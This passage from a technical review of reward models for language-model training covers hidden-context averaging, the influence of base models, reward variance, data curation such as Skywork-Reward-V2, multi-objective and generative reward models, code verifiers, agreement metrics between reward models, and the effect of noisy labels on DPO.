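RM-Bench also compares scalar and implicit reward models trained on the same four preference datasets. The implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher, so their lead on this benchmark doesn't come only from better data. Two of the benchmark's four domains are maths and code, where Razin, Lin and colleagues also found implicit models equal or better. But without the reference model in the formula, the implicit models lost 6 to 14 points, and two of the four models fell below 50%. The same problem could affect the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, whose reward models score answers without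 a reference model.

A reward model's style bias seems to pass to the policy trained with it. Among four reward models used for PPO, those that coped better with misleading style in chat produced policies whose ratings depended less on style. Four models are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

### Preferences that average out

Labels can also conflict because annotators want different things. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Sixty annotators rank them short, medium, long from best to worst, and another 40 rank them medium, long, short. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the medium answer always beats the long one.

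No three scores reproduce those percentages. The best Bradley-Terry fit is about 0.3 for medium, 0 for short and −1.2 for long, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer medium to short, when only 40% do. The reward model would therefore prefer medium to short, although most annotators prefer short. More comparisons by the same people would only make the estimates of these scores more precise.

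In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for missing information that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. In this example, the hidden context is the annotator's group. They proved that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. In this setting, an answer's Borda count amounts to its average chance of beating the others, which is 70% for medium, 60% for short and 20% for long.

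Medium may be a sensible compromise, but the rule works badly when a minority has much more at stake. The paper's example is a college admissions assistant that learns from its users' ratings. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the other 20%, the information could decide whether they can afford college. If answers either mention the grant or leave it out, with no other differences, the reward model scores the answer without it higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however much the grant is worth to the minority.

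Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any deterministic method of learning from such comparisons, not just Bradley-Terry, fails in some cases to rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. But if hidden context affects every answer's value in the same random way, as ordinary inattention might, the method usually still ranks answers correctly by average benefit.

Averaging explains less about differences between tasks than about differences between people. A reward model's input includes the prompt, and a maths problem is easy to distinguish from a request for a poem, so one model can learn a different standard for each. Averaging causes trouble when the prompt leaves out information that determines which response is better, such as who the reader is or what instructions the annotators had.

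Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a case in between. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all the pairs gets no input indicating which criterion applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

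| Training pairs | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is worse than each specialist at that specialist's task. It scores only 4 points below the helpfulness model on helpfulness, but it prefers the harmful answer about seven times as often as the harmlessness model does. This supports the claim that reward models specialise. However, the harmlessness model is useless for judging helpfulness, so neither specialist alone could replace the combined model.

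Their test for hidden context is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. When annotators contradict each other about similar answers, the range widens. From this they compute $r^2$, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within an answer's range}}$$

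An $r^2$ of 1 would mean no sign of hidden context. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for both together. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. No fixed threshold works, because 0.53 is the result for the combined data in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second. A developer has to compare the full dataset with its subsets, using the same version throughout.

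Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range penalises answers that annotators disagree about. This cut the combined model's preference for jailbroken answers to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in the other. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% in both.

### The base model

A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of its abilities. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, partly to study this. Among those trained on the same combined data, the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in maths and 79.8 in safety, while the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7 in maths and 89.6 in safety. The Qwen-based model also beat two 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama line in maths.

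Some of these differences seem to come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Reward models built on the raw Qwen model scored 68.3 in maths, against 61.2 for raw Llama, and later training of the Llama models barely changed their maths scores. Other abilities came from later training. In the Ties domain, the reward model built on raw Llama scored 54.1, while the one built on Llama Instruct scored 76.4.

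Reward models also inherit preferences from the base models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, Google's open models, and traces this to differences in the base models' own probabilities. The differences persisted when the experimenters trained new reward models on the same amount of data from the same source. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same answers.

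The base model matters even more in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 8B SFT, using PPO with each of 17 reward models. They measured the policy's average score on nine standard tests, which was 54.1 before PPO. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with prompts like the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
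| 2 built on Tulu SFT, with Skywork prompts only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones built on Tulu SFT | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but they barely improved the policy. One of the deliberately poor models did as well as the best of them. The Tulu-based model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2.

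Llama Instruct and Tulu share the same pretrained model, split text into tokens the same way, and differ only in their later training, so a clash between model families doesn't explain this gap. The experiment includes no reward models from other families because PPO is complicated to run when the policy and the reward model split text into tokens differently. The evidence covers three reward models and one policy, though the gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the KL penalty. They advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

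A developer can check whether a reward model inherited a weakness from its base model by training two reward models on the same preference pairs, each starting from a different base model. If their scores in a domain differ sharply, the base model is part of the problem. At present, the only reliable way to check whether a reward model will work for reinforcement learning is a short training run with the actual policy.

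### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy poorly. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average. If the policy's four most likely answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the ranking may be perfect, but the scores are all too close to the average to change the policy much.

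In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how well a reward model separates a policy's answers by using reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. They proved that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating the answers any better, so they put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

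In the extreme case, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve true quality, while training with an almost wholly inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model ranks nearly everything wrongly but scores one good answer far above the rest, so the policy soon learns to produce that answer. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so the team also ran experiments with real language models.

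One experiment used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several substitute reward models. One substitute kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the scores, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.111. Another had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Training on the less accurate substitute improved true quality faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model also worked better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256.

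After one training pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, but negatively with accuracy alone. These figures rest on at most seven reward signals, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. In longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could drop because of over-optimisation, which accuracy helps to prevent.

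Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model's scores differ mainly between answers that a policy almost never writes, that policy will learn little from it. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The least accurate one had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased its score the most, but this didn't lead to higher true quality. So even for a single task, no one reward model may be best for every policy.

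Low variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models worked so badly with PPO in Malik and colleagues' experiment, but their results don't establish this. The effect of low variance also depends on the training method. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The DPO loop also depends only on the ranking, but the proofs don't cover it.

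The test takes little compute. A developer samples several answers per prompt from the policy, scores them with each candidate reward model on a common scale, and compares the variance of the scores. The developer also needs to check each model's accuracy on these answers, since a benchmark's answers may differ a lot from the policy's.

### Which failures more data would fix

Missing skills are the easiest to fix, provided the new pairs contain the missing distinction. LitBench did this by training on votes for stories. But training on a narrow set of pairs can weaken a model's other judgments. After Puri and Prakash trained the Skywork model on 1,000 pairs that favoured politeness, the average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3, and it ranked about one pair in ten wrongly. A shrunken scale alone can't explain the errors, because it would leave the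 order unchanged. The politer answers were also less specific, which may have taught the model to prefer reassurance. Their results come mostly from single runs on two models from one developer.

Mixing sources is safer, but it can lower scores in one area. For all five of the smaller starting models, Malik and colleagues got the best average by combining the Tulu and Skywork pairs, but focus scores were 1 to 5 points lower than with the Skywork pairs alone.

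Adding pairs in which length doesn't predict quality can remove a length bias, as it did in LitBench. More data of the original kind won't, because it contains the same shortcut. When annotators' preferences depend on context the reward model doesn't see, extra comparisons aren't guaranteed to help, however many there are. The developer has to record that context, such as the annotator's criterion, and give it to the reward model.

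It is harder to tell when a weakness comes from the base model. The reward model built on Llama 8B Instruct scored 61.7 in maths with the two mixtures combined, slightly below its score with either mixture alone. A large set of maths pairs might raise the score, but switching the base model to Qwen added 10 points without new data.

Training a reward model on pairs of answers sampled from the policy helps correct low reward variance. When Razin and colleagues replaced all of a reward model's standard training pairs with such pairs, its reward variance rose from 0.314 to 0.630 and its accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on the standard dataset fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. Replacing three quarters of the pairs gave nearly the same variance, 0.616, and kept accuracy on the standard dataset at 73.2%.

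## Making one reward model cover more tasks

A developer can try to make one reward model good at more kinds of tasks instead of keeping a separate model for each. The most direct way is to improve its training data. The developer can also give the model several scores to weigh, or have it write criteria before it judges. The developer may not need a reward model at all for tasks where a program can check the answer.

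### More and cleaner preference pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader on RewardBench 2, is an ordinary scalar model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Its training data sets it apart. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models wrote some or all of the text in over 99% of the pairs.

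The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what qualities the user wants, and how to judge the answers.
2. Annotators check some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions, search engines and language models, but make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-checked ones.
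4. For each pair the reward model gets wrong, a search finds up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. Pairs it gets right bring in fewer: four if it gave the correct label a probability of 60%, and one if it gave 90%.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples.

Fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at 10 to 70 cents a pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels for at most about $80,000.

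The second stage needed no human labelling. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the tens of millions that remained. A pair kept its original label if this model ranked its responses the same way, and so did either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed, so many of the rejected pairs had been labelled the wrong way round.

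To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, the team processed the first-stage pairs with weaker versions of it. The scores below are averages over several reward model benchmarks.

| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
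| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did no better than training on the small starting dataset alone. However, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human labels accounted for most of the improvement, but only when the annotators had help. When annotators saw just the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since equivalent subsets of the data differed by up to 0.6. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw the descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well.

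The finished model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. On RewardBench 2, it beat the first-generation Skywork model of the same size in all six domains, by about 15 points in both maths and factuality. An experimental version also trained on the reversed pairs averaged 86.5 on RewardBench 2, closing more than half of the 4-point gap between the leading model and the score from using the best model for each domain.

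The new reward model also trained better policies. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 33.2 on four chat tests before reinforcement learning, 40.9 after training with the new reward model, and 31.6 after training with an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The new Llama-based reward model also raised a Qwen2.5 7B policy from 40.0 to 52.3, so a reward model can work well with a policy from another family, a combination that Malik and colleagues didn't test.

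But the procedure favours tasks with clear answers. Annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they couldn't tell which answer was better. Information requests and coding make up 73% of the data and creative writing 4%. If the model judges stories badly, the reason may be that the writing pairs don't contain the kind of difference that separates a good story from a competent one. A shortage of pairs is unlikely to be the reason, because 4% of the curated pairs would still be about a million, over twenty times as many as Fein and colleagues used to train a reward model to judge stories.

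Liu and colleagues accept that one reward model may not capture conflicting preferences. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Stating the intended preference for each pair seemed to help, but they considered these findings too preliminary for the main paper.

### Several scores, weighted by the prompt

A conventional reward model has to combine helpfulness, accuracy and safety into one number. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 scores and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Earlier multi-score models usually used fixed weights.

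One approach keeps the weights of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model fixed and adds a layer that predicts ratings for 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The layer is trained on eight datasets of rated answers. Unlike preference pairs, these ratings show how large the difference between two answers is.

They then trained a small network, the gating layer, that reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. This network learned from preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the combined score:

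$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the weight of objective $i$ for prompt $x$, and $r_i(x,y)$ is the predicted rating of answer $y$. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the formula subtracts part of the verbosity rating from each. Wang and colleagues set each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

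The following example uses invented numbers and only two objectives. It assumes a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety.

| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Adjusted helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

For a maths question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, and A would win. For a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous answer, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, and B would win with the same ratings. An ordinary scalar model could learn to shift its standards in the same way, but developers couldn't see the shift as they can by inspecting the weights from ArmoRM's gate.

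On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the model it started from. It gained about 11 points in reasoning and 12 in difficult chat, but lost 2.5 in ordinary chat. This advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues ran both models on seven benchmarks, where ArmoRM averaged 67.4 and its starting model 67.5. ArmoRM was ahead on both versions of RewardBench but 5.6 points behind on RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of everyday task. One likely reason is that all 19 scores come from the same frozen model, so the gate can change how much each score counts but can't add information the model lacks.

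Some later work has used ArmoRM mainly for its separate scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on mixtures of two of the scores, then tests them on scores left out of training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, uses ArmoRM as a stress test because what raises its total score varies from prompt to prompt. Better data has worked much better than a gate for covering more tasks. The Skywork model, which gives a single score, averages 18 points more than ArmoRM on the same seven benchmarks.

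### Writing criteria before judging

A generative reward model can write a different standard for each prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the answers against them, and then gives scores. Because its output varies, it can run several times in parallel with different principles each time, and a vote across the runs determines the final reward. A second reward model, called the meta reward model, can improve on a plain vote.

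DeepSeek-GRM-27B and an older scalar Skywork model are reasonable to compare because they are both based on Gemma 2 27B. Liu and colleagues list results for both. In the table, PPE Preference measures agreement with human votes from the site Chatbot Arena, and PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
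| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (scalar) | 94.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 |

With the meta reward model, the generative model is about 4 points better at predicting human votes and about 1 point better on PPE Correctness and RMB, but 4 points worse on RewardBench. The two teams used different training data, so the written principles may not explain even these differences. The much smaller scalar model in the last row beats both by a wide margin.

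LMUnit, a rubric-based method from 2024, breaks a request into separate requirements and has a language model test the answer against each one. On RewardBench 2, the version built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model beats a scalar reward model of the same size and family in every domain. It leads by 10.5 points in focus and 6.9 in precise instructions, but only 1.7 in maths. Explicit criteria seem to help most in judging whether an answer does what the user asked.

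Reasoning before the verdict also helps on other tasks, though less on knowledge questions. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs with a known correct answer, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 69.4 on reasoning problems at its low reasoning setting and 89.8 at its high one. Its coding score rose from 83.3 to 100. Its knowledge score rose only from 63.0 to 67.5, well below the 76.6 of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. With enough reasoning, a judge can work out whether a proof or program is right, but it can't work out a fact it never learned. o3-mini dates from early 2025, so newer judges may know more.

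Generative reward models need more computation than scalar ones, because writing an assessment takes much longer than outputting a score. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports timings that give a rough idea of the difference. On one graphics processor, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters scored eight programs for each of 467 problems in 146 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds per program. A 7-billion-parameter model took 979 seconds to write eight tests for each problem, or about 0.26 seconds per test. If a critique takes about as long to write as a test, one generative judgement uses roughly seven times as much computing time as a scalar one, and a vote over 32 judgements uses over 200 times as much.

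Such votes don't always raise scores much. J1, another family of generative reward models, gained between 0.3 and 2.7 points on the two PPE tests from voting over 32 samples. For heavy workloads, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), recommends lightweight checks or a cascade that sends only some answers to the compute-heavy judge.

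### Using a verifier where answers can be checked

A verifier can replace the reward model for much of maths and code. For code, the verifier extracts the program from the policy's answer and runs it on a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with several reward models by training Qwen3 policies on 24,000 programming problems with carefully checked tests. The table shows the average share of correct programs on four coding benchmarks.

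| Source of the reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, a code reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Verifier | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler, a code reward model | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The verifier clearly beat the general reward model, though the comparison is a little unfair. When using CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer without a single valid program. Adding the same rule to the general reward model raised the 8B policy's score to about 32.0, still 5 points below the verifier's.

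CodeScaler did better than the verifier, but training it still required one, because its training pairs come from an earlier run in which a verifier marked each program as right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues attribute its advantage to finer-grained scores. The policy writes eight programs per problem. If all eight fail, the verifier gives each a 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem, whereas CodeScaler can still rank them.

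A learned reward model also reintroduces errors that a sound verifier avoids. CodeScaler scored a correct program above an incorrect one 88% of the time. Its top-scoring programs were on average 28% longer when they were wrong than when they were right. In one case, it gave a score of 3.97 to a correct program of 278 characters and 7.53 to a wrong one of 661 characters.

A verifier's accuracy depends on the quality of its tests. Zhu and colleagues found a coding problem in a public dataset that allows inputs from 3 to 30, but its automatically generated tests stop at 9. A program that tries every possibility passes them all, though it would be far too slow for larger inputs. Test quality also affected the policies. The 8B policy reached 33.5 instead of 37.0 when Zhu and colleagues trained it with a verifier on another dataset, where a language model had written the tests.

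Verifiers also can't score tasks without an accessible correct answer, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out. Many check only the final result, so the policy gets no information about which step went wrong. CodeScaler extends scoring to problems that have no tests, but adding 20,000 of them raised the 8B policy's score only from 38.6 to 39.6. This approach still doesn't cover stories, advice or most conversation.

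### Does training on code improve judgement elsewhere?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a reward model's judgement in general. On RM-Bench, CodeScaler, which had further training on code, scored higher than the general Skywork model in chat (83.0 against 80.6), maths (79.9 against 75.0) and code (76.9 against 73.6). The two models' safety scores were almost the same.

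CodeScaler's starting point explains much of this result. Zhu and colleagues trained it from the comparison model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from 26 million pairs on all kinds of subjects. They added 52,574 pairs of programs, plus some programs written for the wrong problem. The model could therefore judge chat before they trained it on code, and only the source of the extra 2.4 points remains unexplained.

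The size of the gain is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues measured an RM-Bench average of 81.4 for the Skywork model, but its developers report 82.6. Using the developers' figures reduces CodeScaler's overall gain from 2.7 points to 1.5. The gain falls from 2.4 to 1.3 for the 4-billion-parameter versions and from 2.2 to 0.1 for the 1.7-billion-parameter versions. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is probably fairer, since they tested both models themselves, and chat and maths scores rose at all three sizes. But an effect this small could depend on details of the test set-up.

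Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of code data by training a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, one of which contains 300,000 pairs of programs. The model trained on those pairs scored 72.5 on RM-Bench, while a model trained on all the datasets together scored 70.2. But the code-trained model did worse than the combined model on RMB (57.2 against 73.7) and on human votes (56.6 against 65.5). Training on code pairs alone can therefore produce a reward model that scores well on RM-Bench but judges everyday answers poorly.

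RM-Bench mostly tests whether a reward model can spot errors, a skill much like telling a working program from a broken one. CodeScaler's gains are reasonable evidence that this skill carries over from code to maths and to factual errors in chat. Finding out whether the benefit goes further would require testing CodeScaler on RMB or on stories, and comparing it with a copy of the Skywork model given the same amount of extra training on general pairs.

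## Measuring how often reward models disagree and what that does to training

A developer who can't find one reward model for every task may use several at once, and these will sometimes rank the same pair of answers differently. The developer can measure how often the models disagree without using human labels, but it is harder to work out how much the disagreement harms the policy.

### Agreement on the policy's own answers

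How often reward models agree depends on which answers they compare, so the developer should measure agreement on answers from the current policy. They sample several answers per prompt, pair them in random order and have every reward model pick the better answer in each pair. Then they count how often each two reward models pick the same answer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their four reward models on pairs of answers that Llama-3-8B wrote to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They report agreement as an F1 score, with one model's picks as the reference. F1 combines how often the reference picks answer A when the other model does with how often the other model picks A when the reference does. If both models pick A about half the time, F1 roughly equals the plain agreement rate, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

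Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's agreement was 0.77 with Zephyr-7B-Alpha, 0.58 with Eurus-7B-KTO and only 0.43 with OLMo-7B-Instruct. If the pairs were in random order, Qwen and OLMo picked opposite winners more often than the same one. The four models disagreed more on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the variety of tasks. That is plausible, but the increase could also arise because WildChat answers vary more in length and often have no single correct version.

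Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *CHIRP* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images, compares GPT-4V's judgements with human ones in two experiments. Raw agreement was 67.5% in the first and 63.7% in the second, but kappa was 0.10 and 0.20. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement in the first experiment and 54% in the second.

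When answer pairs are shown in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it adds little. Kappa is more useful when judges grade single answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models graded whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, and any two of them agreed 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of the answers counted as fully supported, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement. Even so, the preference pairs built from these grades changed little from one judge to another. Developers should therefore measure agreement on the labels used in training as well as on the grades used to build them.

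Agreement can also fall during training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in random seed, then turned each copy into five reward models using the same data. On held-out summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of less than a point. Yet when two models from different copies ranked the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

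To track how much the reward models agreed during reinforcement learning, the team sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and had each reward model rank them. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, so a developer who measures agreement only at the start will probably overestimate agreement later in training.

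These reward models had the same design and training set, and nearly the same accuracy, so specialising in different tasks can't explain their disagreements. Frequent disagreement is therefore weak evidence that reward models specialise.

### Disagreement, error and different aims

When exactly one answer in a pair is right and two reward models disagree, one of them is wrong, which limits how often accurate models can disagree. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, they must agree on at least a fraction $a + b - 1$ of these pairs. In the reasoning part of RewardBench, Qwen scored 90.4% and OLMo 71.7%, so they must have agreed on at least 62% of the pairs. On MMLU they agreed on about 43%.

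One reason may be that the two models judge Llama's answers less accurately than those in RewardBench. Another is that in many of the MMLU pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, and the reward models may be disagreeing about wording or length. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, Llama-3-8B got about 66% of MMLU questions right. At that accuracy, two answers to the same question differ in correctness at most 45% of the time. To measure errors, a developer should count only the pairs where a verifier finds one right answer and one wrong one.

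Reward models can also disagree because they are trained for different aims. Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness models, for example, disagreed over jailbreaks. Voting between such models can't determine how much each aim should count, and better labels won't remove the conflict if improving one aim makes the other worse.

Human disagreement can help show whether reward models disagree because they apply different standards or because one is mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) groups response pairs by how much annotators agreed and compares the score gaps that reward models give at each level. It also identifies divisive prompts where the task is ambiguous. If reward models disagree mainly where people do, different standards are the more likely explanation.

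Agreement among reward models doesn't prove that a label is right. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in the group gave a high score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

### When a majority vote beats its best member

Suppose three reward models pick the right answer 80%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are:

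- All three are right: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288
- The 80% model and exactly one other are right: 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.384
- Only the two 60% models are right: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072

In total, the vote is right 74.4% of the time, which is better than the average of the three models (66.7%) but worse than the best one. A developer who knows which model is best does better using it alone, but one who doesn't know does better with the vote than with a random pick.

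The vote can beat the best model if the others are good enough. With one model of accuracy $a$ and two of accuracy $b$, it does so when

$$\frac{b}{1-b} > \sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

For $a$ = 80%, the other two need to be right more than two thirds of the time. Voting therefore works well when the models are about equally good at a task and poorly when a specialist is combined with weaker models.

The result also depends on how the errors overlap. If the two 60% models always make the same mistakes, they outvote the better model every time they are wrong, and the vote is right only 60% of the time. If no two models are ever wrong about the same pair of responses, the vote is always right.

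Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, measured the accuracy of a vote among four small reward models on pairs from RewardBench 2 and from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. All the figures are somewhat too high because Wu and Lu dropped pairs that none of the four models judged correctly.

| Share of labels correct | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Factuality part of RewardBench 2 |
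|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 79.9 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| Best of the four | 81.4 | 87.7 | 84.3 |
| Majority vote | 83.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |

On HelpSteer3, where the four reward models score within 4 points of each other, their vote scores higher than any single model. On RewardBench 2, where they are 10 points apart, the vote scores above their average but below the best model. In factuality, it scores below their average.

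Overlapping errors explain much of this. Given the four models' accuracies on RewardBench 2, a vote among them would be right about 93% of the time if their errors were independent and a coin flip settled ties. If every tie counted as a mistake, the vote would still be right 88% of the time, more than the 85.6% that Wu and Lu measured.

### What reversed labels do to DPO

A vote among reward models gives the policy one label per pair, with no information about their disagreement. If the developer switches between reward models instead, the policy can train on opposite labels for similar pairs. The DPO loss shows how these conflicting labels affect training.

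Let $m$ be the margin, the term for the better answer minus the term for the worse one, $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$. If a fraction $q$ of the labels for a pair is reversed, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta m) - q\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its slope is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta m) - (1-q)]$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = 1-q$. Solving for $m$ gives the best margin:

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

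*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version that also allows for uncertainty in the clean labels. The table gives the margin for $\beta$ = 0.1 and how much the policy would raise the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's.

| Labels reversed | Best margin | Change in relative probability |
|---|---|---|
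| 10% | 22.0 | 3.5 billion times |
| 20% | 13.9 | 1 million times |
| 40% | 4.1 | 58 times |
| 50% | 0 | None |

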